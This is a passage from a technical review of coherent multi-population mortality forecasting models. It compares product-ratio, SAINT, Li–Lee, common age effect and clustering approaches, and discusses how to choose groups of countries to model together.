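Hyndman, Booth and Yasmeen (2012), in *Coherent Mortality Forecasting*, apply the functional time series model to combinations of the countries' death rates. For N countries they use the geometric mean of the rates, called the product, and each country's ratio to it:

p(x,t) = [m_1(x,t) × … × m_N(x,t)]^(1/N)

r_i(x,t) = m_i(x,t)/p(x,t)

For two populations with death rates m₁ and m₂, the product is p = √(m₁m₂) and the ratio is r = √(m₁/m₂), so m₁ = pr and m₂ = p/r. The forecaster smooths the rates, calculates the products and ratios, and fits a separate functional model to each. The scores for the product can follow any time series model, including one with a trend. The scores for the ratios must follow stationary models, whose forecasts settle at a constant mean. Multiplying the forecast product by a country's forecast ratio gives its forecast death rates, and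 the ratio between any two countries' forecast rates tends to a constant.

On the log scale, the product is the countries' average and the ratio is each country's deviation from it, so the split resembles Li and Lee's, but it uses several components for each part. The geometric mean also gives every population equal weight, whatever its size.

Forecasting the product and the ratio separately is safe only if they are not strongly correlated. Hyndman and colleagues justify it by noting that if X and Y have equal variances, X + Y and X − Y are uncorrelated. The log product is half the sum of the two populations' log rates, and the log ratio is half their difference. The argument weakens if one population's death rates vary much more than the other's, as Danish rates do compared with American rates.

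Hyndman and colleagues applied the method to men and women in Sweden and to the states of Australia, and the same formulas work for countries. They modeled the ratios with fractionally integrated models. Shang explains that the order of differencing in these models need not be a whole number. When such a model is stationary, the effect of a shock fades much more slowly than in a first-order autoregression, which suits deviations that last for decades but are not permanent.

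### SAINT and the split in the variance

Jarner and Kryger designed the SAINT model (Spread Adjusted InterNational Trend) in 2008 to forecast mortality in a small population by linking it to a larger one. Jarner and Dengsøe extend it to a group of countries. They add up the deaths and person-years of all the countries and fit a model to the totals, which gives an international death rate M(x,t) for age x in year t. Any model can be used for this step. Jarner and Kryger used an elaborate one intended to give precise estimates of improvement at old ages, and Jarner and Dengsøe used Lee–Carter.

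Each country's death rate is the international rate adjusted by a spread:

log m_i(x,t) = log M(x,t) + y₁(t) + y₂(t)r₂(x) + y₃(t)r₃(x)

The forecaster chooses r₂ and r₃ in advance, as a straight line and a parabola in age, and estimates only the y's, which differ by country. y₁ measures how far the country's mortality is above the international level overall. y₂ measures how this gap differs between old and young ages, and y₃ measures how it differs between both ends of the age range and the middle. Because the shapes are fixed, the estimates for one year depend only on that year's data and mean the same thing in every country. Li and Lee's b_i(x) is different in each country and can be hard to interpret.

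The three y's follow a stationary vector autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous year's values of all three. Jarner and Kryger argued against including a constant term, and without one every country's central forecast converges to the international rate. Jarner and Dengsøe include a constant, so each country's central forecast settles at a fixed distance from the international rate.

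If the international trend and the spreads are independent, the variance of a country's forecast log death rate has two parts:

Var[log m_i(x,T+h)] = Var[log M(x,T+h)] + Var[spread of country i at age x, h years ahead]

The variance of the common trend is the same for every country. With Lee–Carter as the trend model, it grows without limit because future shocks accumulate and the drift is estimated with error. The spread variance differs by country but levels off because the spread is stationary. At long horizons the trend variance dominates, so every country's forecast is about equally uncertain.

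Under separate random walks, by contrast, a country with jagged data gets a wide interval at every horizon, as Denmark did. The table illustrates the size of the difference with forecast variances calculated from invented values, under a separate random walk for each country and under a SAINT-type split. The international index has yearly shocks of variance 1 and 40 years of data. Each country has a single spread series that follows a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9, with shocks of variance 0.25 in a smooth country and 2 in a jagged one.

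| Horizon | Separate: smooth | Separate: jagged | Jagged interval wider by | Split: smooth | Split: jagged | Jagged interval wider by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 3.2 | 57% | 1.3 | 3.0 | 54% |
| 10 years | 15.8 | 38.8 | 57% | 13.7 | 21.7 | 26% |
| 30 years | 66.3 | 163.0 | 57% | 53.8 | 63.0 | 8% |
| 60 years | 189.5 | 465.8 | 57% | 151.3 | 160.5 | 3% |

One year ahead, the two methods give nearly the same forecast variance for the country with jagged mortality, since a bad winter there affects both equally. Thirty years ahead, the separate random walk gives that country two and a half times the variance of the split model, because it adds up the yearly fluctuations. The lower variance is correct only if the spread between the country and the common trend is stationary, so that those fluctuations cancel out. If the country's deviations from the trend are permanent, the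 variance of the spread also grows with the horizon, and the split model's narrow interval will miss too often.

### Shared age patterns without a shared index

Kleinow (2015), in *A common age effect model for the mortality of multiple populations*, shares a different part of the model. All countries have the same age patterns of change, but each has its own indices:

log m_i(x,t) = a_i(x) + b₁(x)k₁ᵢ(t) + b₂(x)k₂ᵢ(t) + ε_i(x,t)

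Kleinow estimates b₁ and b₂ by common principal component analysis, which fits one set of age patterns to the variation in all countries' data at once. Under this model, when mortality falls, it falls in the same proportions across ages in every country, though by different amounts in different years.

This formula does not prevent the countries from diverging, and Kleinow made no projections. Enchev, Kleinow and Cairns (2016) add a forecasting step in *Multi-population mortality models*. They model the first indices, k₁ᵢ(t), as random walks with correlated shocks and one drift for all countries, and the second indices as stationary autoregressions. Because the countries share both b₁(x) and the drift, their central forecasts become parallel in the long run.

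This makes the model coherent by the ratio definition but not by Shang's. The gap between two countries' first indices is a random walk without drift. If the yearly shocks have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the gap has a standard deviation of 1 after one year and 5.5 after thirty. The central forecast therefore keeps the present gap between two countries, but the gap could widen or narrow a great deal. In the Li–Lee model, the expected gap returns to its historical average and the uncertainty about it levels off. For an insurer with customers in two countries, the choice between growing and levelling uncertainty could matter more than the choice of central forecast.

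In *Semicoherent Multipopulation Mortality Modeling*, Li, Chan and Zhou describe an earlier model by Cairns and colleagues (2011) that uses one age pattern for two populations. The index of the population treated as dominant follows a random walk with drift. The difference between the two indices follows a first-order autoregression, so the other population's index always returns to a path parallel to the dominant one's.

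### Models with several common components

Li and Lee use one common component and one country component. Shang's multilevel functional model allows several of each:

f_i(x,t) = μ(x) + η_i(x) + R(x,t) + U_i(x,t)

Here f_i(x,t) is the smoothed log death rate, μ(x) is the average curve for all populations together, and η_i(x) is population i's average difference from it. R(x,t) is the common trend and U_i(x,t) is population i's own trend. Shang extracts principal components from the combined data to estimate R, subtracts the result from each population's curves, and extracts more components from the remainder to estimate U_i. At each stage Shang keeps enough components to account for at least 90 percent of the variation.

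The method works for any number of populations, though Shang presents it mainly for men and women. In British data from 1922 to 2009, one common component accounted for more than 98 percent of the variation in mortality for both sexes combined. The common trend accounted for 94 percent of the variation for women and 95 percent for men.

An automatic procedure then chooses a time series model for each score. Li and Lee's model assumes that country indices are stationary, but in Shang's multilevel model the procedure may find a trend in a population's own scores and extend it, making the forecasts diverge. It found no such trend in the British data, and the forecasts for the two sexes stayed together. The multilevel model therefore does not guarantee coherent forecasts. It is less likely to impose a false assumption, but its long-run forecasts depend on whether a statistical test detects a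 trend in a few decades of data.

Other researchers have adapted factor models, which describe many series through a few common ones, to groups of dozens of populations. Gao, Shang and Yang (2019) extract principal components from each population's curves separately, which reduces each population to a few scores per year. They then describe the scores of all the populations through a small number of common factors, forecast the factors, and reverse the steps to recover the mortality curves. Tang, Shang and Yang, in a paper separate from their work on clustering, first reduce the populations' many series of curves to a few common series, and then reduce these to a few numbers per year.

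Both models share information across populations and have far fewer series to forecast than separate models for each population would. But they do not ensure coherent forecasts, because each population has its own weights on the common factors. If a factor has a trend, forecasts for populations with different weights can diverge.

| Model | What the countries share | What each country has of its own | What keeps forecasts together |
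|---|---|---|---|
| Li–Lee | One age pattern and one index | Average curve, age pattern, index | Stationary country index |
| Product-ratio | Geometric mean of the rates | Ratio to the mean | Stationary ratios |
| SAINT | International death rates, shapes of the spreads | Size of the spreads | Stationary spreads |
| Common age effect | Two age patterns, drift of the main index | Average curve, two indices | Common drift, for central forecasts only |
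| Multilevel functional | Average curve, common components | Own average and components | Nothing, unless the country trends turn out flat |
| High-dimensional factor | A few common factors | Weights on the factors | Nothing built in |

### Which model fits best

Enchev and colleagues compared the Li–Lee and common age effect models on death rates at ages 60 to 89 in Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland from 1961 to 2010. They chose countries that are closely related and similar in size. They also tested two simpler versions of Li–Lee. In one, all countries' deviations from the common trend have the same age pattern, b(x). In the other, the deviations follow the common trend's age pattern, B(x).

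They estimated every model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed deaths most probable. They ranked the models by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + log(n) × number of free parameters

A lower BIC is better. With n = 9,000 death rates, an extra parameter improves the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 4.6. The parameter counts and log-likelihoods below come from Enchev and colleagues' 2015 slides, and the BIC values come from their 2016 presentation.

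| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common age effect | 776 | −46,370 | 99,805 | 1 |
| Li–Lee | 726 | −46,716 | 100,043 | 2 |
| Li–Lee, deviations follow B(x) | 502 | −48,477 | 101,525 | 3 |
| Li–Lee, one b(x) for all deviations | 531 | −48,397 | 101,628 | 4 |

The common age effect model has 50 more parameters than Li–Lee, and its log-likelihood is 346 higher, more than the 228 needed to justify them. It uses few parameters for age patterns and many for time, with two yearly indices for each country. Li–Lee has one common index, one index per country and a separate age pattern for each country's deviations. The simpler versions, which drop those separate patterns without adding a second country index, fit much worse. So even in six similar countries, deviations from the common trend did not all follow one age pattern over time.

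Enchev and colleagues also found the Li–Lee estimates unstable. The estimated index for Austria changed markedly when they dropped the last ten years of data. Estimating all parameters at once and estimating the common trend first gave qualitatively different country indices. They traced the problem to the likelihood, which has several peaks, so the estimates can depend on the starting values of the search. The common age effect model did not have this problem. Forecasters using the Li–Lee model can avoid part of it with Li and Lee's original step-by-step method, which fits somewhat worse.

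This ranking is based on fit to past data, so it does not show which model forecasts better. The common age effect model fits better largely because its country indices are flexible, and a forecaster has to extrapolate each one.

### Testing whether deviations are temporary

Coherent forecasts look reasonable on a chart because the model assumes that countries' deviations from the common trend fade. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

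In Jarner and Dengsøe's SAINT example, the fitted autoregressions for Japan, Portugal and Spain were not stationary. They dropped these three countries and Finland, where data problems prevented them from estimating the spreads in some years, leaving 14 of the original 18. They suggest that other estimation methods or time series models could allow the missing countries to be included. But Japan, Spain and Finland had three of the four lowest projected death rates for 2070 in the separate forecasts. The parallel forecasts for the remaining countries therefore omit most of the countries that had been diverging from the group toward lower mortality, so they are weak evidence that deviations are temporary.

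Stationarity is hard to establish even with good data, because over half a century a series that returns slowly to its mean looks much like one that never returns. With 50 years of observations and a true φ of 0.9, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.06. The estimate could easily be 0.84 or 0.96. At 0.84, 17 percent of a deviation would remain after ten years, compared with 66 percent at 0.96.

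Arnold and Glushko propose cointegration as a test. Two series that each wander without a fixed mean are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary, so that a long-run relation links them. Arnold and Glushko fitted Lee–Carter models to deaths from five groups of causes in France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, and England and Wales from 1952 to 2014, and tested the resulting indices in pairs. Many pairs were cointegrated, but others were not, although the countries are neighbours with similar economies.

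Cointegration between two countries' mortality indices does not imply coherence. If one index always falls twice as fast as the other, the first minus twice the second is constant, so the two are perfectly cointegrated. But if both countries had the same age pattern, the ratio of their death rates would change forever. Arnold and Glushko also allow relations that include a linear trend, under which the indices can move steadily apart. Support for a coherent model would require evidence that the difference between the countries' log death rates is stationary.

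The historical case for coherence is that countries became more alike over long periods. Li and colleagues cite Chris Wilson, who compared life expectancy around the world in 1950–55, 1975–80 and 2000 and found global convergence, and Kevin White, who found similar convergence among 21 high-income countries between 1955 and 1996. A plausible mechanism is that treatments, medical knowledge and habits spread between rich countries, so a country that falls behind can copy the leaders. Jarner and Dengsøe accept that differences at any one time may be large but think differences in the rate of improvement are unlikely to last.

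Some departures from a common trend have lasted a long time. According to the National Academies' *Explaining Divergent Levels of Longevity in High-Income Countries* (2011), American women aged 50 in 1980 could expect to live another 30.6 years, the same as the average for nine other countries. By 2007 the American figure had risen by 2.5 years, compared with 3.9 on average in the other nine, 5.2 in Italy and 6.4 in Japan. The gap widened steadily. A forecaster in 1980 who expected the United States to stay level with the others would have been wrong by 1.4 years by 2007.

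d'Albis, Esso and Pifarré i Arolas (2014), in *Persistent Differences in Mortality Patterns across Industrialized Countries*, formally tested for convergence between 1960 and 2008 and rejected it. Mortality patterns converged during the 1960s and then diverged, most sharply from the end of the 1980s. The former socialist countries of eastern Europe account for this divergence, while differences among Western countries stayed broadly constant.

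The last finding is largely consistent with coherent models, which require gaps between countries to stay bounded and predict broadly constant differences. It does count against models such as SAINT without a constant term, in which every country converges to the same level, and against grouping eastern and western Europe together based on data that end before 1990. *Convergence and divergence in mortality*, a global study covering 1990 to 2030, also finds no single worldwide pattern, but it does find groups of countries that have followed very similar paths.

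For less developed countries, coherence may be too weak an assumption. A Nanyang Business School article argues that forecasts should allow these countries' mortality to converge gradually to that of more developed countries. A model that brings each country back to its average historical ratio would predict that a poor country's disadvantage will persist, or even return after the country has begun to catch up.

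### Letting countries diverge within limits

Li and colleagues studied men aged 55 to 85 in the United States and in England and Wales from 1901 to 2010, two populations for which the assumption of a common trend is doubtful. With a shared age pattern, the two mortality indices declined at clearly different rates from the 1990s, with no sign of converging. One index had also fallen persistently faster than the other in 1940–50 and 1970–80. Yet in forecasts from the coherent model of Cairns and colleagues, the gap between the two countries began moving towards its long-run level immediately after 2010 and reached it in less than ten years, although nothing in the recent data suggested so quick a change.

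In 2010 the reinsurer Swiss Re issued 50 million dollars of bonds, known as Kortis, whose repayment depended on how far mortality improvements among men aged 75 to 85 in England and Wales diverged from those among American men aged 55 to 65. If divergence can last longer than a coherent model allows, the model understates the range of possible gaps, and investors who rely on it will misprice the bonds.

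Li and colleagues propose a compromise called semi-coherence, which sets a tolerance corridor for the gap between two countries' mortality indices. While the average gap over the past few years stays inside the corridor, each index follows its own trend and the countries may diverge. Once the average leaves the corridor, the model switches to parameters that pull the gap back. A corridor of zero width makes the model fully coherent, and one of infinite width lets the countries diverge indefinitely, as in separate forecasts.

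Semi-coherence fits the history of these two countries better than an immediate return to a fixed gap, since their indices have moved at different speeds for decades at a time without separating permanently. The width of the corridor is hard to choose because gaps that take decades to open and close will have reached its edge only a few times in a century, which leaves little data for estimating where the edge lies. In a 30-year forecast, the gap may never reach the edge of a wide corridor, and the result will be close to two separate forecasts, with all the noise in their estimated drifts. A narrow corridor brings back the pooled trend, along with the risk that the countries are less alike than the model requires.

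## Choosing which countries to model together

Joint models pool the speed at which death rates fall, the age pattern of the decline, or both, but nearly all let each country keep its own level of mortality. Countries with very different death rates can therefore share a model if their rates fall at similar speeds in the long run. If the model also uses a common age pattern, death rates must fall fastest at the same ages in every country. When the speeds differ by more than the threshold derived earlier, pooling adds more error than it removes.

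Forecasters cannot observe a country's long-run rate of mortality improvement, only a noisy record of its past, so researchers group countries by traits they can observe. Some use region, income or low mortality, and others use an algorithm to group countries by features of their death rates. With either method, the usefulness of the group depends on how closely those traits are related to the future trend.

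### Following a low-mortality leader

Forecasters often assume that mortality in other countries will follow the path of the countries where it is lowest. They can build this assumption into the product-ratio method by pairing each country with one low-mortality leader and keeping only the forecast for the follower.

With data for 1950 to 2014 and Japan as the leader, this method forecasts mortality in 17 other countries more accurately than separate forecasts do. Over horizons of 1 to 20 years, the average error as a share of the true death rate is 17 percent lower for women and 41 percent lower for men. The improvement is large for Czechia, Denmark and Hungary, where mortality fell irregularly. Within a country, using women, who have lower mortality, as the leader for men cuts the error for men by 11 percent, but using men as the leader for women raises the error for women by 11 percent.

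Low mortality alone does not make a country a good leader. Australia works about as well as Japan. Using Spain or Switzerland improves the forecasts for women, but the forecasts for men are little better than separate forecasts, or even worse. The reason is unclear. The comparison also makes the method look better than it should, because all four leaders ranked near the top for life expectancy in 2014, the last year of the test. A forecaster in 1991, when the first forecasts start, could not have known that ranking, and countries that end up near the top have often improved quickly over the test period.

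### A reference group of high-mortality countries

Rabbi and Mazzuco (2018), in *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries*, applied the Li–Lee model to Belarus, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine, with no low-mortality leader and a common trend taken from all nine countries together. They compared the results with seven single-country models, four of the Lee–Carter type and three of the Hyndman–Ullah type, and published the comparison for women.

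The Li–Lee model was the most accurate for Latvia on both of their measures, and for Slovakia on mean squared error. But they had fitted it to data from 1970 to 2010, and the single-country models to periods that differed by country. The advantage disappeared when they fitted every model to the 1970–2010 data. The table gives mean squared errors one year ahead.

| Country | Years used to fit the single-country models | Li–Lee | Seven single-country models |
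|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 1970–2013 | 0.051 | 0.107 to 0.140 |
| Latvia | 1970–2010 | 0.051 | 0.028 to 0.075 |
| Slovakia | 1962–2014 | 0.109 | 0.111 to 0.197 |
| Slovakia | 1970–2010 | 0.109 | 0.040 to 0.062 |

The Li–Lee model also gave the lowest 40-year forecasts of life expectancy for Bulgaria, Hungary, Latvia and Slovakia, partly because the models were fitted to different periods. When all the models were fitted to the same years, only Slovakia's Li–Lee forecast was still the lowest. For Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, the Li–Lee model and most of the single-country models predicted that women's life expectancy would fall by 2050.

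Rabbi and Mazzuco blame the reference group. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine went through a severe mortality crisis in the 1990s, and they have more people than the other six countries combined. The common trend therefore reflected their irregular record, which carried into the forecasts for countries such as Hungary, where women's death rates were lower than the group's. Rabbi and Mazzuco also forecast each country's own index as a random walk with drift, whereas Li and Lee use a series that returns to its mean. The countries' forecasts could therefore diverge, so the results are better evidence about the choice of group than about coherence.

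Weighting is one way to keep large countries from dominating the common trend. Hatzopoulos and Haberman (2013), in *Common mortality modeling and coherent forecasts*, multiply each country's deaths and person-years by a weight so that every country has the same total deaths in a year. This leaves death rates unchanged and gives every country equal influence on the common trend, but it also increases the influence of noise in small countries.

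### Catching up with richer countries

Li and Lee suggested using a low-mortality reference group for high-mortality countries, on the optimistic assumption that these countries would catch up. *Coherent Mortality Forecasting for Less Developed Countries* (2021) models this catch-up as gradual and applies the approach to China, Brazil and Nigeria. The benchmark is a Li–Lee model of ten richer countries (eight in western and northern Europe, plus the United States and Japan).

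The forecast begins with the country's own Lee–Carter drift d and age pattern b(x), which then move towards the benchmark's D and B(x):

d(s+1) = (1 − w(s))d + w(s)D

b(x,s+1) = (1 − w(s))b(x) + w(s)B(x)

The weight w(s) depends on the gap in life expectancy between the country and the benchmark. It starts at zero and reaches one when the gap has shrunk to a long-run value, which the paper estimates from how the country's gap has narrowed in the past. The estimates are 3.9 years for China and Nigeria and 5.6 for Brazil. The weight reaches one in about 2022 for China and about 2029 for Brazil, but for Nigeria it is still only 0.58 in 2100.

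The gradual change avoids two problems. First, past improvement in China was fastest among the young, and a Lee–Carter model extends this imbalance indefinitely, so it predicts little progress in old age. The combined approach forecasts a Chinese life expectancy at 65 of 24.4 years in 2100, compared with 22.2 from Lee–Carter alone. Second, the ordinary Li–Lee model does not work for Brazil and Nigeria, because the estimated autoregression coefficients of their country indices are 1.03 and 1.09, and any value above one makes the deviation from the benchmark grow every year.

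The weight plays a similar role to the one in partial pooling, but it reflects a belief that development makes mortality patterns alike, not how noisy the country's own record is. The paper judges its forecasts for 2100 by how plausible they look and does not compare them with later data, so it provides only weak evidence for gradual convergence.

### How Tang, Shang and Yang sort countries

Tang and colleagues replace judgement with an algorithm that moves countries between groups until each is in the group that describes it best. They use simple averages to split each country's smoothed log death rates into the same four parts as Shang's multilevel model: the overall mean, the country effect, the common trend and the country's own trend. Suppose that at one age country A's log rate goes from −4.0 to −4.4 and country B's from −3.6 to −3.8. The overall mean is −3.95, the country effects are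 −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B, and the common trend goes from +0.15 to −0.15. A's own trend is the remainder, which goes from +0.05 to −0.05 because A improved faster than the average. B's goes from −0.05 to +0.05.

Each part is still a whole curve over age, so Tang and colleagues reduce it to a few principal components, enough to account for at least 90 percent of its variation. For the two trends they use a dynamic version of the method. Ordinary components ignore the order of the years, but the dynamic version also takes into account how each year's curve varies with those of the years before and after. This gives more weight to persistent movements, which are the ones a forecaster can extrapolate.

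The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Standardise each country's curves, put the curves of all countries and years together, and extract two to four principal components. Each country becomes a table of scores with one row per year.
2. Group these tables by k-means, which assigns each country to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
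3. Estimate the four-part model within each group.
4. Take one country out and re-estimate its group without it. Rebuild the country's curves from the mean and age patterns of each group in turn, and measure the average distance between the rebuilt and actual curves.
5. Move the country to the group with the smallest distance. Do the same for every country, then return to step 3 until no country moves.

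If the country were not left out, it would influence its own group's patterns, and countries in small groups would be too likely to stay in them.

Step 4 has a weakness as a guide to pooling trends, because the rebuilt curves combine the group's age patterns with scores from the country's own data. A country can therefore match a group closely if the same ages move together, even if its mortality falls at half the group's speed. The comparison mainly tests whether countries share age patterns, and only indirectly whether they share a drift.

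### Tests on simulated groups

The true grouping of real countries is unknown, so Tang and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data. They generated two groups of 25 series, with 61 yearly curves per series, and repeated this 100 times for each design. They compared the share of series the algorithm grouped correctly with the shares for seven other clustering methods. With two equal groups, random guessing would place about half the series correctly.

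| What differs between the two groups | Tang and colleagues | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Only how long movements persist | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Only the average curves | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Only the age patterns of the series' own trends | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Only the age patterns of the common trend | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| The age patterns of both trends | 0.99 | 0.72 |

In a more complicated design with nine age patterns per group, the algorithm classified 99.9 percent of the series correctly, while the best alternative classified 81 percent correctly.

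The first row confirms the weakness of step 4. When the groups had the same average curves and age patterns and differed only in how their movements faded over time, the algorithm did no better than chance. Plain k-means on the scores did better because it compares the paths of the series year by year. The second row is less useful for forecasting than it looks, since a joint model lets countries keep different average curves. None of the designs gave the groups different drifts, so the simulations do not show whether the algorithm can separate countries that improve at different speeds.

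### The groups they found

Tang and colleagues then applied the algorithm to 32 countries, using data for 1960 to 2000. K-means started with seven groups for women, ten for men and ten for both sexes combined. Reassignment reduced these to three, six and five, respectively.

| Data | Largest group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21 countries: most of Europe, Japan and the United States | Belarus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia, Ukraine, Iceland and Luxembourg; Australia, Canada and New Zealand |
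| Men | 19 countries: most of western Europe, Czechia, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Belarus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine; Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia; Iceland and Luxembourg; Portugal; Russia |
| Both sexes | The same 19 | As for men, except that Russia joins Belarus, Ukraine and the Baltic states |

Tang and colleagues attribute the groups to geography, lifestyle, ethnicity and economic conditions. This fits the eastern groups well, but it doesn't explain why Icelandic and Luxembourgish women are grouped with Russian women. Iceland and Luxembourg have the two smallest populations in the data, so noise is a more likely reason. Portuguese and Russian men each form a group of one, so the joint model cannot improve their forecasts.

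The largest group may be too mixed, since it puts American and Japanese women together although their life expectancies at 50 moved steadily apart after 1980. Even so, the final groups gave more accurate forecasts on average than single-country models for both sexes. The first k-means groups did worse than single-country models for women, so reassignment seems to improve on them.

### Clustering before or during the fitting

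Most researchers cluster first and fit the joint model afterwards. Hatzopoulos and Haberman fitted a separate model to each of 35 populations for 1960 to 2006, summarized each population's overall level of mortality as a single time trend, and clustered those trends. This comes closer than step 4 above to comparing how fast mortality is improving.

One study used fuzzy c-means, a method related to k-means that gives each population a degree of membership in every group, adding up to 100 percent. After trying several numbers of groups, the researchers chose two. Death rates fell steadily in the western group, while in the eastern group they were almost flat for men and fell only slightly for women. Swedish men had 99 percent membership in the western group, and Lithuanian men had 1 percent. The countries in between, and Iceland, were harder to place.

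| Membership of the western group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 87% | 78% |
| Poland | 44% | 73% |
| Slovakia | 42% | 60% |
| Hungary | 18% | 33% |
| Iceland | 93% | 15% |

Putting each country in exactly one group would hide that Poland was nearly on the boundary. Iceland's figures again suggest that noise in a small population's data can determine which group it is put in.

The western group included all 17 countries that Kevin White had chosen for a study of converging life expectancy. White chose countries that had been continuously democratic and whose income per head in 1970 was at least half the American level. Judgement and an algorithm can therefore agree closely on a group's core members, so the algorithm matters most for borderline countries. Hatzopoulos and Haberman took their common trend from 19 western countries with data from 1947 onwards.

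Other researchers estimate the groups and the mortality model together. Schnürch, Kleinow and Korn, in *Clustering-Based Extensions of the Common Age Effect Multi-Population Mortality Model*, start from Kleinow's model, in which all countries share the same age patterns of change, and let subgroups have their own. De Araújo and colleagues describe the variants. In a two-step version, k-means sorts the b(x) curves from separate Lee–Carter models, and an information criterion sets the number of groups. In the fuzzy version, each country's age pattern is a mixture of a few common ones:

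b_i(x) = w_i1 B₁(x) + w_i2 B₂(x) + … + w_iG B_G(x)

The fitting procedure estimates the weights w and the patterns B together. With 30 countries and 90 ages, a separate age pattern for each country requires 2,700 parameters, while three common patterns and their weights require 360. A country such as Poland can also borrow information from two groups at once.

Estimating the groups and the forecasting model together produces groups that suit the model. A two-step method may cluster countries on something other than what the model fits. De Araújo and colleagues cite work by Susanna Levantesi and others that clusters countries by life expectancy before fitting a forecasting model, but countries with the same life expectancy can have quite different death rates by age. But a forecaster can inspect the groups from a two-step method before using them and correct an odd result such as Iceland's.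 Joint estimation also makes the already difficult search for groups harder, because the best grouping depends on the parameters and the best parameters depend on the grouping. Some neural networks similarly learn groups during training.

Neither approach guarantees a common trend. In the models of Schnürch and colleagues, as in Kleinow's original, countries share only age patterns. A forecaster who wants to pool drifts needs to check separately that they are similar.

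### The East–West split and the countries in between

De Araújo and colleagues reviewed 27 papers that cluster countries by mortality from all causes. A division between eastern and western Europe recurred across the papers, whatever the purpose of the clustering. The reviewers also applied four clustering methods to one dataset covering 30 countries from 1960 to 2010, with both sexes combined.

| What the method compares | Groups | Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia | Portugal |
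|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of ages at death | 3 | Separate group with Bulgaria | West |
| Lee–Carter age pattern, b(x) | 2 | West | West |
| Probabilities of death at all ages and in all years | 2 | East | East |
| Life expectancy at birth over time | 2 | East | West |

Every method put Belarus, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia and Ukraine in the eastern group and kept the same 18 mostly western countries together. The central European countries changed groups depending on which feature the method compared. Their level of mortality resembled the East's, but their age pattern of change resembled the West's, so they belong with the West in a model that shares only age patterns.

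The one fuzzy method (third row) put Portugal 52 percent in the East and Czechia 50 percent. It put the United States, which no method grouped with the East, only 63 percent in the West. Other studies sometimes placed the United States, Portugal and Finland outside the western group too. The grouping also depends on which countries are in the data. *Convergence and divergence in mortality*, which covers nearly the whole world, groups eastern European countries with some in Asia and North Africa.

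### How many groups

K-means requires researchers to choose the number of groups in advance. With the elbow method, they plot the spread within groups against the number of groups and look for the point where adding more groups stops reducing the spread much. They can also use the silhouette score, which compares each country's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Tang and colleagues look for the largest jump in 1/√d_k, where d_k is the spread within groups when there are k groups.

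De Araújo and colleagues complain that researchers rarely examine whether such rules suit mortality data. In their own replication, the quality measures favoured two groups under all four methods, although they chose three in one case to show more detail. This is not surprising, because the measures reward groups that are compact and far apart, and the gap between East and West is the widest in the data. A forecaster, however, needs to know whether mortality will improve at the same speed in the countries within each group.

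Splitting the countries further also reduces the gain from pooling drifts, because small groups get less of it. Sorting countries by how fast their mortality fell in the past can lose even more of the gain, because an estimated drift is partly noise. The table extends the earlier illustration, with 20 countries, 40 years of data, yearly shocks of variance 1 that are independent between countries, and a 30-year forecast. It adds a method that splits the countries into faster and slower halves by estimated drift and pools within each half. The figures are forecast variances and assume normally distributed drifts and shocks.

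| True drifts | Separate forecasts | One group | Faster and slower halves | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 52.5 | 31.1 | about 45 | 31.1 |
| Different, with τ = 0.2 | 52.5 | 65.3 | about 57 | 44.3 |

In the first row, the faster countries were faster only by chance. Sorting puts the lucky records in one half and the unlucky ones in the other, so averaging within each half no longer cancels the luck, and about two thirds of the gain from pooling disappears. In the second row, sorting separates countries that really differ and beats one large group, but forecasting each country separately is better still. Partial pooling across all 20 countries does at least as well as any other method in both rows.

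Clustering therefore helps most when it uses information other than the estimated drift, such as age patterns, region or causes of death. A statistical grouping that agrees with one of these is somewhat less likely to be the result of chance.

### Groups that change, and fair tests

Most clustering methods assign each country to one group for the whole period, but countries move between groups. De Araújo and colleagues describe work by Meslé and Vallin, who clustered European countries by their death rates in 1965 and again in 1995. Over those 30 years, the gap between East and West widened and the gap between North and South narrowed. Meslé and Vallin attribute much of the East's lag to alcohol, smoking and accidents, and to cardiovascular deaths not falling there as they did in the West.

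The eastern group has since split. When Hatzopoulos and Haberman clustered the eastern populations separately, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine formed a distinct group in which mortality rose after 1990, while in most of the others it began to fall. In De Araújo and colleagues' data, Czechia, Poland and Slovakia have recently moved closer to the western pattern. A forecaster who groups countries by their averages since 1960 may therefore tie Poland to a trend it no longer follows. Using only recent years, or giving them more weight, makes the groups more current but also noisier. Fuzzy membership partly addresses this by letting a country belong to both groups to different degrees.

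Tests of a grouping must also use years that played no part in forming it. Tang and colleagues formed their groups on data from 1960 to 2000 and tested forecasts on 2001 to 2010. It is harder to notice that the test years have influenced the grouping when researchers try every number of groups from two to ten and report the forecast error of the number that did best in those years. That error will be lower than should be expected in other years, because the best of the nine results is partly due to luck.

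A cleaner design uses separate periods to form the groups, choose their number and test the forecasts. With data for 1960 to 2010, these could be 1960 to 1990, 1991 to 2000 and 2001 to 2010. That leaves only 31 years for forming the groups. The mortality crisis in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine also fell in the middle period, so the number of groups that worked best then might reflect the crisis more than any lasting differences between countries.

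## Machine-learning models trained on many countries

The joint models above require forecasters to decide in advance what countries share, such as a trend or an age pattern, and often which countries to group together. Machine-learning models learn more of this from the data. A typical one has a single set of parameters estimated from all countries' death rates at once, so its forecasts for two countries differ only because it receives different inputs for them.

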